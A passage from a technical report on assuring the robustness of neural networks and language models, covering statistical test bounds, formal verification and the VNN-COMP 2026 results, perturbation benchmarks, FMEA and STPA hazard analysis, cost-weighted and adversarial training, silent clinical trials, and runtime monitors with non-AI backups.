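(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%. For any large number n of clean tests, 3/n is a good approximation.

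The bound applies only to the conditions that the developers sampled. Suppose dense fog makes up 2% of real driving and the detector fails in 20% of those cases. If the test contained no dense fog, the detector could pass all 3,000 cases and still fail in about 0.4% of real ones from dense fog alone, four times the bound. If the test included dense fog in proportion to real driving, only 60 of the 3,000 cases would have it, and passing all 60 would show only that the failure rate in dense fog is below about 5%. To show that the rate is much lower, a developer has to test dense fog far more often than it occurs.

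### What a proof of robustness states

Formal methods use a mathematical argument instead of a sample. In the three steps Part 2 describes, engineers express the network as a mathematical model, write the requirement in the same terms, and use a program called a verifier to check whether the model meets the requirement. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO/IEC prepared Part 2 with the European committee JTC 21.

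The most common requirement is local robustness, which means that the decision is unchanged for every input within a distance ε of a given one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a formal version, which in slightly different notation is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here x is the original input, f(x) is the list of the network's scores for the possible classes, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε = 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 2. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so the requirement can cover about 10²¹⁴⁷ different images, far too many to test individually.

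A network can satisfy the definition and still be wrong, for example by stably classifying a van as a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually report "certified accuracy", the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved stability.

A local proof also covers only one input and those close to it. Proofs for 10,000 images give engineers no guarantee about the next image the camera takes. A global property holds for all valid inputs, but engineers must be able to specify which inputs are valid. Part 2 gives aircraft collision avoidance as a suitable case, because inputs such as distance and speed have a clear meaning and known limits. It is much harder to specify which combinations of pixels form a valid street scene.

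### Intervals through a tiny network

A simple way to prove such a property is to pass whole ranges of numbers through the network. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both 0.5, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1, so each lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The network has one hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score is 0.3 − h. A positive score means "safe to proceed".

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.4 − 0.6 and largest at 0.6 − 0.4, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
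2. The hidden unit replaces negative values with zero, so h lies in [0, 0.2].
3. The score 0.3 − h lies in [0.1, 0.3].

Three lines of arithmetic show that the score never falls below 0.1, so the decision is the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

This method can fail to prove a property that is true. If we add a second hidden unit, g = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and change the score to 0.3 − h − g, then by the same steps g also lies in [0, 0.2], and the calculated range for the score is [−0.1, 0.3]. Because the lower end is negative, the verifier cannot prove the property. But h and g can't both be positive, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂, so the true minimum is still 0.1. The calculated minimum is too low because the method treats the two units as independent and combines their worst cases. In a deep network, this error can grow from layer to layer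 until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything.

Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ lies in the range [−0.2, 0.2], where h is never above the line 0.1 + z/2 and g is never above the line 0.1 − z/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, z cancels and h + g is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

Straight-line limits are also approximations, and when they are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then g is zero and the score is at least 0.1. The other case is the same with the roles reversed. Each further unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that limit how fast their outputs can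 change, notes that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks of this type, so no known method is fast in every case. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that developers have to choose between complete verifiers, which can take exponential time, and incomplete ones, which lose precision on deep networks.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

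Researchers compare verifiers every year at a competition called VNN-COMP. The latest results are in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools entered. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 24 sets included 467 networks and 3,373 individual problems, each with its own time limit.

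The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, the size of VGG16, an image classifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting problems into cases. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

The 94% describes the competition's problems, not the share of useful properties that engineers can prove. A deliberately simple baseline entry solved 46% of those problems. One set, which uses six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier, gives a better picture of the difficulty. The table shows the two versions for each of two noise levels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

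| Network and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At a change of 8/255, which a person would barely notice, the verifier could certify only about a third of the images, and even ordinary accuracy was under 60%. Unfinished proofs complicate the comparison between the two networks at 2/255. The wide one has lower certified accuracy, but if every unfinished case turned out to be robust, it would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%, so a regulator who compared only the certified figures could prefer the less robust network.

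Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or claimed a counterexample without producing a valid one. One tool did so 955 times, after a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, and the winner did so once. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a more worrying error in another team's tool, which certified outputs as robust when they weren't. An attacker could have used the error to pass off a fragile model as safe. Even a correct method can give wrong results through rounding, because computers only approximate the exact numbers that the mathematics assumes.

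The competition's organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, but they describe this as a longer-term goal. Until then, an organisation that relies on a proof in a safety case should name the verifier and its version, and preferably repeat the proof with a second tool.

### How robust current language models are

Language models are too large for this approach. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. It is also hard to define a small change to a text, since changing one letter turns "now" into "not". Researchers therefore measure how much performance drops instead.

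In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. Judges found that 99.8% of the sampled changes kept all the important information. The table gives the worst drop for each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the question | Added context | Rewording |
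|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger models handled stray symbols much better than smaller ones, but size helped little with typos. The small effect of rewording may be partly an artefact, because another language model wrote the new versions and may have made the questions tidier than the originals.

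Romanou and colleagues also separated the effect of a question's difficulty from brittleness, the effect of its wording. If a model answers one question correctly in all four of its wordings and another in only two of four, its overall accuracy is 75% and the variance of its results is 0.1875. Differences between the questions contribute 0.0625 of that variance and wording contributes 0.125, so brittleness accounts for two-thirds of it. In the real data, brittleness accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. This is an upper limit, because each model answered each version only once and some answers would have changed even with the same wording.

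In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated typing errors by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of the words. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. Turning on its thinking mode made the drop larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Filler words such as "um" did almost no harm to the open models, probably because a typo breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments, while "um" leaves the other words intact. Spell-checking did not reliably restore the lost accuracy. Corrupted numbers caused most of the failures in mathematics, but a wrong digit can change the question itself, so some of that loss may not be a lack of robustness.

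Two models with the same score on a clean test can differ greatly in robustness. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both predicted the output of short programs with about 99% accuracy. On altered inputs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. When the altered input would make the program crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error in only 15% of cases, compared with 72% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

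Researchers disagree about whether such changes alter model rankings. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, whereas *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the order of 34 models stayed largely the same under rewording. Both results can be true, because models that differ by one point swap places easily, while a long list that runs from very weak to very strong models keeps its general order. A hospital choosing between two leading products is comparing models with close scores, so a small change to the test could reverse their order.

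#### Errors that averages hide

A fall in average accuracy is a poor measure of serious decision errors. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small models that turn an operator's request into measurable targets for a computing service. The models were supposed to reject invalid requests. When requests were reworded, rejection rates fell in 15 of 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 points, while the score on valid requests fell by at most 9.4 points. A developer who tracked only valid requests would have missed the larger problem of models accepting instructions they had previously refused. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the losses but did not remove them.

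The decline can also be sudden. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four models lost accuracy gradually over four levels of severity, then sharply at the fifth. The strongest, o4-mini, fell from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at the fifth level, which included questions with impossible premises that almost no model handled properly. A linear extrapolation from the first four levels would not have predicted the drop.

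Agents are also difficult to test because an early mistake can affect every later step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability improved more slowly than capability. Most agents coped well with the simulated faults in their tools, but their response to reworded instructions varied widely.

#### Distribution shift and pressure

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined changes in real requests, rather than typos and rewording invented by a tester. The researchers trained one model on prompts from an earlier period and another on prompts from a later one, then had both answer the later prompts. The first model's answers lost to the second's more often as the gap in months grew. Differences between user groups and regions had a similar effect. GPT-4o judged the answers, so the result depends partly on its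 preferences, but the pattern supports the draft standard's rule that organisations repeat their tests in operation.

Models often give way under adversarial pressure. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured how often four open models retreated from an answer when someone challenged the basis of their knowledge. At the first level of pressure, the models gave way at least partly on 24% to 68% of answers, and completely on 3% to 11%. Nemotron 3 Super, which resisted best at first, gave way in 43% of cases at the second level, twice as often as Mistral Small. The researchers processed two of the models with a newer version of their pipeline, so small differences between models mean little.

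Developers have since replaced many of these models, but the figures are evidence that high accuracy on clean questions did not guarantee robustness in 2025 and 2026. A buyer therefore has to test the current version.

### Whether small perturbations miss the real failures

Many engineers object that proofs about small numerical changes have little to do with how systems fail in practice. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) makes this point about images. When a camera moves or tilts, every pixel can change a lot even though the scene is the same, so a limit on the change to each pixel doesn't describe such changes well.

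The competition's own problems support the objection. In one set, a robot's camera moves slightly, but the example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree, which is probably less than the robot's motors shake it. Another set tests reworded sentences. The versions of each sentence are converted into lists of 30 numbers, and a verifier checks that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains them. The box includes points that match no sentence, and a new rewording can fall outside it.

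A proof about tiny changes would not have covered the triage failure either, because changing a blank to 16 is not a small numerical change. The same is true of fog, skateboards and new types of patient. For failures like these, a drop in performance measured on realistic data is better evidence than such a proof.

Such proofs are still useful. Sensors produce small errors, and so do differences in arithmetic when a system moves to a new chip. Attackers look for the rare failures that random tests miss, and a proof shows that there are none within the range it covers.

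The objection is also weaker against proof in general, because engineers can choose a property that fits the hazard. In Part 2's example, the network must recognise a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, and the work on homographies extends this to changes of perspective. The 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that compare two runs of the same network. For the triage model, such a property could be that when a patient's heart rate is already above the normal range, a further increase never lowers their urgency rating. With only a few inputs, a verifier might be able to prove this for every possible patient. But engineers must first write the hazard down as a formula, and nobody has one for "a person on a skateboard", so testing will remain the main source of evidence for cameras and text.

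### Who decides how much is enough

The triage developer in the first section could choose the limit on lost accuracy. The draft also lets the organisation set the thresholds for targeted tests and failure probabilities. The pedestrian detector fails in fog with a limit of 3 points but would pass with a limit of 6.

A single figure would not work for all neural networks, for the same reason that the FDA does not set one for all medical devices. The draft does require a documented justification, which an auditor can at least challenge.

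Two suppliers can call their products robust under the same standard after very different tests. The European robustness standard could adopt the draft's procedure, but to meet the Commission's criteria it would need firmer rules for choosing the numbers.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and sets some thresholds that apply to every system. Its framework rates a system from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including robustness, and reports each score separately. A few results override the rest. For example, an agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% of cases or more gets a safety rating of 0, whatever else it does well. Fixed thresholds make products easier to compare, but the same threshold doesn't suit every use. An agent that acted unsafely 19% of the time would avoid the automatic 0, yet few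 hospitals would accept it. The framework has not yet been validated in real deployments.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a threshold has to reflect how severe the failures are as well as how many there are.

A better method is to derive the limit from how much harm is acceptable. The emergency department in the first section sees 50 urgent cases among 1,000 patients. If its doctors will accept at most one extra missed emergency per 1,000 patients after a software change, the limit is 1 in 50 emergencies, or 2 percentage points. Across all patients, the same limit is 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice in ordinary accuracy figures. To show with 95% confidence that a change meets the limit, the developer would need to test it on 149 emergencies, about the number expected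 among 3,000 patients, and find no new misses.

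## Preventing serious errors before deployment

A developer who will accept at most one extra missed emergency in 50 from a triage model still has to build one that stays within that limit. Before release, developers can search for hazards, change the training data, change how training weights errors, and run the finished model without letting it make decisions. Any of these can improve average performance without removing the worst errors.

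### Two ways to look for hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. A team lists the components of a product, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail and what would follow. It scores each failure for severity, for how often it is likely to occur and for how hard it would be to detect, then multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number. A short version for the triage model, with scores from 1 to 5, might look like this:

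| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing-rate field | Contains a false normal value | An emergency gets a low urgency score | 5 × 1 × 4 = 20 |
| Complaint field | Contains a typing error | The score shifts by one level | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 |
| Server | Returns no score | Nurses sort patients on paper | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |

The table includes the failure that later caused the harm, but a team working down from the highest score would deal with typing errors first, because frequent minor errors can outscore rare severe ones when frequency and severity are multiplied. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses and found that 16 also set a separate threshold for severity. Most of these treated a severe failure as high-risk even when its multiplied score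 was low.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands, or missing commands, that create a hazard in particular circumstances. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the context and the resulting hazard. Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen.

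In triage, the software is a controller and its action is to give an urgency score.

| How the action goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No score for an unconscious patient | The software requires a complaint |
| Wrong for the context | A score of 4 for a collapsing patient | Nobody counted the breaths, and the record shows 16 |
| Too late | A score of 1 after a 20-minute wait | The software waits for a complete record |
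| Ends too soon | An urgent flag disappears before a doctor comes | The flag expires when the shift changes |

No component has failed in the example in the second row. The records system fills blanks as its supplier intended, and the model calculates a reasonable score for the record it receives. An FMEA team can find the same problem, but only if somebody considers that a plausible number could be a failure.

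The nurse is also a controller. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who use diagnostic software, and the possible causes it lists include automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. A nurse might notice that a patient is grey and sweating and still leave the 4 in place.

Developers can apply FMEA or STPA to training as well as to the finished product. Clause 11 of TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, suggests an FMEA of the training process to find sources of bias. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards of learned components. The paper's extended version of STPA, which also covers decisions made during development, found more hazards but took longer.

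### What each method finds

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Groups of seven took turns using FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through combinations of causes.

| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
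|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students found about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA, and took about a quarter more time. However, they had little experience of safety analysis and produced only nine group lists in total. The percentages also count only requirements that at least one group found, so they leave out any that every group missed.

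Experienced analysts got closer results from the two methods in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). They analysed a car's collision avoidance system and found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. In the paper's table of matches, 8 of the FMEA hazards and 11 of the STPA hazards have no counterpart, although a diagram gives 9 for STPA. One author carried out the FMEA and another the STPA, so some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

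The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times. The lists contain 22 and 21 hazards, with 13 on both, so the same method suggests a total of 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36, compared with the 30 identified. This assumes the searches were independent, but analysts who read the same documents tend to overlook the same hazards, so the true total is probably higher.

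STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication between components, but it has no step for ranking hazards by severity. A team that can use only one method therefore has to choose between STPA's detail and FMEA's ranking of what to fix first. In radiotherapy, most teams choose FMEA. Three-quarters of the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed used it, and a tenth used STPA.

The same review found that teams most often recommended new procedures (62% of studies) and extra checks (54%), but very few redesigned the process to remove the source of an error. For triage, an extra check might mean that a nurse reviews every low score. But nurses leave the breathing rate blank because they have no time, and they wouldn't have time for the review either. Removing the source of the error would mean that a blank field stays blank.

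All of these comparisons count hazards identified on paper, not accidents avoided. A pilot at Google comes closer to measuring an effect on serious errors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, though the estimate is Google's own and was made in hindsight.

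### Covering rare cases in the data

Once the team knows about a hazard, the developer has to make sure that the model learns to handle it. In the words of TR 5469, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Clause 9 ties the data to the hazard analysis through four criteria. For the hazard "collapsing patient, breathing not counted", a developer could ask:

1. Do the data contain such patients at all?
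2. Do they cover the reasonable variations, such as sepsis as well as heart attacks, and nights as well as days?
3. Are there enough different examples of each variation?
4. Do the results stay stable under changes that a person would consider irrelevant, such as an abbreviated complaint?

A random sample of records rarely passes the third check. If such patients make up 1% of arrivals, 1,000 records contain about ten of them. Clause 10 therefore suggests making the frequency of rare, high-impact events in the data proportional to their risk rather than to how often they happen. If p is the natural share of the hazardous cases and s is the harm of an error on one of them, relative to an error on any other patient, their new share is

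ps / (ps + 1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and s = 50, the share is 0.5 / 1.49, or about 34%.

To make collapsing patients 34% of the training data with only ten records, the developer would have to use each record 50 times. The model might then memorise those ten patients instead of learning what collapsing patients have in common, and a wrong label on one record would also count 50 times. New records are better but slow to collect, while simulated ones are quicker but may not be realistic. Whatever the developer adds for training, the accuracy figures for the hospital still have to reflect the real mix of patients, in which these cases are 1%.

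Augmentation creates new examples by altering existing ones in ways that leave the right answer unchanged, for instance by shifting or rotating a photograph. The triage developer could copy the records of emergencies, overwrite the breathing rate with 16 and keep the correct urgency score. The model would learn to rely less on a rate of 16 and more on heart rate, temperature and the complaint. This targets the serious error directly, but the model would also make less use of the breathing rate when a nurse really has counted 16 breaths. It also covers only the default value that the developer thought of, so the failure might have returned if the supplier had chosen 18.

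In conventional software, engineers can usually check each safety measure separately. But the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk also affect how an AI model handles other risks, so developers have to repeat the earlier tests after every addition.

### When the more accurate model does more harm

Suppose that two triage models assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are emergencies.

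| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 2 |
| Other patients wrongly marked as emergencies | 30 | 98 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Harm, if a miss counts 50 and a false alarm 1 | 530 | 198 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but does more than twice as much harm. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure of 50. Model B has 8 fewer misses and 68 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever a miss is more than 8.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

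*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The researchers set its decision threshold to catch at least 90% of these cases, because missing one would be particularly harmful. In the last trial, the model caught 97% of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 46% of the 636 that didn't, so its accuracy was about 59%. A program that never flagged anything would have been 89% accurate but would have missed all 75 kidneys that needed surgery.

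Developers can build costs into training by multiplying each error by a weight:

(1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, xᵢ is a patient's record, yᵢ is the correct answer, f(xᵢ) is the model's output and L measures how wrong that output is. The weight w(yᵢ) would be 50 for emergencies and 1 for all other cases. Using each emergency record 50 times has the same effect.

An option that takes less work is to leave the model unchanged and change the threshold. If p is the estimated probability that a patient is an emergency, the expected harm of a low score is 50p, and that of a false alarm is 1 − p. The software should therefore mark the patient as an emergency whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%, whereas the threshold that maximises accuracy is 50%. This works only if patients with an estimate of 2% are emergencies about 2% of the time. TR 5469 cautions that a model's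 raw confidence needs careful calibration before anyone can treat it as a probability. A developer who applies the weights in training and then also lowers the threshold counts the extra harm of a missed emergency twice.

Moving the threshold exchanges one type of error for another without making the model better at telling patients apart. Fixed weights are a simplification, since the hundredth false alarm of the day is worse than the first if it keeps a doctor away from a real emergency. No weighting helps when nothing in the record distinguishes a collapsing patient from a healthy one.

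### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training prepares a model for deliberately chosen perturbations. Its objective is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is an input from the training data and y is its correct answer.
- δ is a change to the input, and ε is the largest change allowed.
- f_θ is the model and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- L is the size of the error.
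- The inner maximum is the worst error that any allowed change can produce.
- E is the average over the training examples.
- The outer minimum means that training looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

The training program takes an example, searches for a small change that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered example. It keeps the correct answer y fixed, so the allowed changes must not affect what the correct answer is. Faint noise on a photograph meets this condition, but raising a breathing rate from 16 to 35 does not, because the patient then needs a different score.

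The objective guards against the worst change to each input but still averages over inputs. A triage model could score well by classifying 950 ordinary patients correctly under every perturbation to their records while misclassifying many of the 50 emergencies. To target serious errors, the developer has to multiply the maximum for each input by the cost weight w(y).

Each step of the search needs about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly 11 times as much computation. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls too. The image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition came from a related kind of training. Those built to withstand the larger changes were more than 25 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than those built for the smaller ones. The results don't show whether the extra mistakes fell on classes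 where errors would be serious.

Robustness to one perturbation doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) found that image classifiers outperformed people on the distortion they had been trained on, but that training on black and white speckles did not make them robust to another type of random noise. Language models are also uneven. GPT-5, for example, lost far more accuracy to typing errors than to stray symbols. A developer therefore needs evidence of robustness to each perturbation that the hazard analysis identifies.

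TR 5469 describes several other techniques that make a model less sensitive to disturbances. Regularisation discourages extreme parameter values, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and randomised smoothing averages the answers to many noisy copies of an input. Clause 9 also describes large models as too sensitive and suggests using a smaller one where it meets the other objectives. That advice does not transfer easily to language models, since larger models were much more robust to stray symbols in Romanou and colleagues' tests. TR 5469 gives no figures for how much any of these techniques helps. Clause 10 recommends a system that tolerates failures over one that relies on a better model alone.

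### Running a model before it has authority

In a staged release, an organisation gives a new model influence step by step. It first runs the model beside the existing process on live cases, without showing anyone the results. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts it third of six stages, after tests on old data and on data from other places and periods. The later stages are a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring.

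Kwong and colleagues ran their kidney model in a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020. On old data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. This figure is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50. It flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 that didn't need surgery. Because it missed no kidney that needed surgery, it would have had a perfect result in a trial that counted only missed cases.

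The team first suspected that the problem came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more right-sided obstructions. Telling the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one raised the score only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The training images had been JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting them raised the score to 0.85. Because the team had found this fix by studying the trial data, the new score was not an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91.

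The failure closely resembles the triage update, because a change in the surrounding software altered the model's input for familiar cases. In this case, the hospital found the failure before any child's treatment depended on the result.

The second trial was still too small for some groups. Only six of the girls' kidneys needed surgery. The model identified all six, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a model that misses up to 39% of such cases. Very rare events may not appear in a trial. A trial with 1,000 patients has only about a one in ten chance of including something that happens to one patient in 10,000. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore requires developers to stress-test a model during the silent stage with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

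Silent trials also don't measure automation bias, since nobody sees the output. A hospital can take on that risk gradually. For example, after the silent stage it could let the triage model move patients up the queue but not down, so that its mistakes cause false alarms rather than missed emergencies.

Hospitals don't yet run silent trials consistently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the patients' eventual diagnoses. There were no formal guidelines. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international project called CANAIRI is now writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

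Some hospitals already use results from shadow-mode trials in their safety documents. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that first ran in shadow mode in Britain's National Health Service. Staff used the results to configure the software and prepare its safety case.

Later stages are even rarer. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for evidence on the 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reported that they could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and that only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Silent trials may be more common than this suggests, because hospitals don't always register them.

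A silent trial before the first release would not have caught the triage failure, because the records update came later. The hospital could have tested the update the same way, by running the old and new versions of the records software side by side for a few weeks and comparing the model's scores. Any difference in score for the same patient would have come from the software. Unlike a test with altered records, this comparison would have worked without anyone guessing that the supplier would fill the blanks with 16.

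## Detecting and limiting errors in operation

Running the old and new records software side by side would catch a harmful update only if the hospital knew it was coming. Otherwise, the triage model is already scoring real patients when the data change, so the hospital needs a way to notice the problem and limit the harm while the system is running.

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes three architectures for detecting and limiting AI errors in operation. Engineers can design a system to switch from the AI to a backup when it detects danger, restrict the AI to actions known to be safe, or combine the outputs of several models by voting. They can also use more than one of these architectures together.

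### Switching to a non-AI backup

The first architecture works in four steps:

1. The AI component runs normally and its output takes effect.
2. A monitor checks the component's inputs, outputs or internal state for signs of failure.
3. If the monitor detects danger, a switch replaces the AI's output with that of a backup built without AI.
4. The backup keeps the system in a safe state. It can be a simpler controller or a "null action" such as cutting the power.

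The backup for triage could be a table that assigns urgency from heart rate, temperature and complaint. It would rank patients less finely than the model, but doctors could check every line.

The monitor can check the model's inputs or its outputs, and this choice affects which errors it catches. An input monitor can detect unfamiliar cases before the model's answer takes effect, but separate limits on each field are not enough, because the training records may include 90-year-olds and heart rates of 180 but no patient with both. An output monitor compares the result with a known limit or with another model's result. It can also catch bad results from familiar inputs, but only if they look wrong. A score of 4 for a collapsing patient is wrong but within the valid range, so a limit check would miss it.

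TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI, but engineers then have to justify its independence from the main model. A monitor trained on the same triage records as the main model might also treat 16 breaths a minute as reassuring.

### Restricting the AI to safe actions

In the second architecture, the AI stays in control but a supervisor limits what it can do. In the simplest version, a non-AI function calculates the acceptable range of outputs for the current input and corrects any output outside it. For example, a hospital could require a score of 1 or 2 for every patient with a heart rate above 130. If the model returned a 4, the supervisor would change it to a 2.

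The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the system just imitates the limiter. For example, if a hospital's limits allowed only one score for each record, the hospital could remove its scoring model without losing anything.

Fixed limits also work badly for anything with momentum. A speed of 50 km/h is safe on an open road and disastrous five metres from a wall. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set, a group of states from which the system can always remain within the group. For a car approaching a wall, ignoring delays, the condition is

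v² ≤ 2ad

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and d the distance left.

A supervisor can use this condition to reject any command that would take the car outside the set. According to TR 5469, such sets are usually conservative and don't actively steer the system back towards safety, so engineers can have a conventional controller take over when the system reaches the edge of the set. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar combination for machines that use large general-purpose models. A "shield" blocks or modifies individual bad actions, and a safe controller takes over when the assumptions behind the AI's use no longer hold.

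### Simplex and runtime assurance in aviation

Control engineers have used the switching design since the 1990s under the name Simplex. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed for testing new controllers and updating control software on safety-critical equipment.

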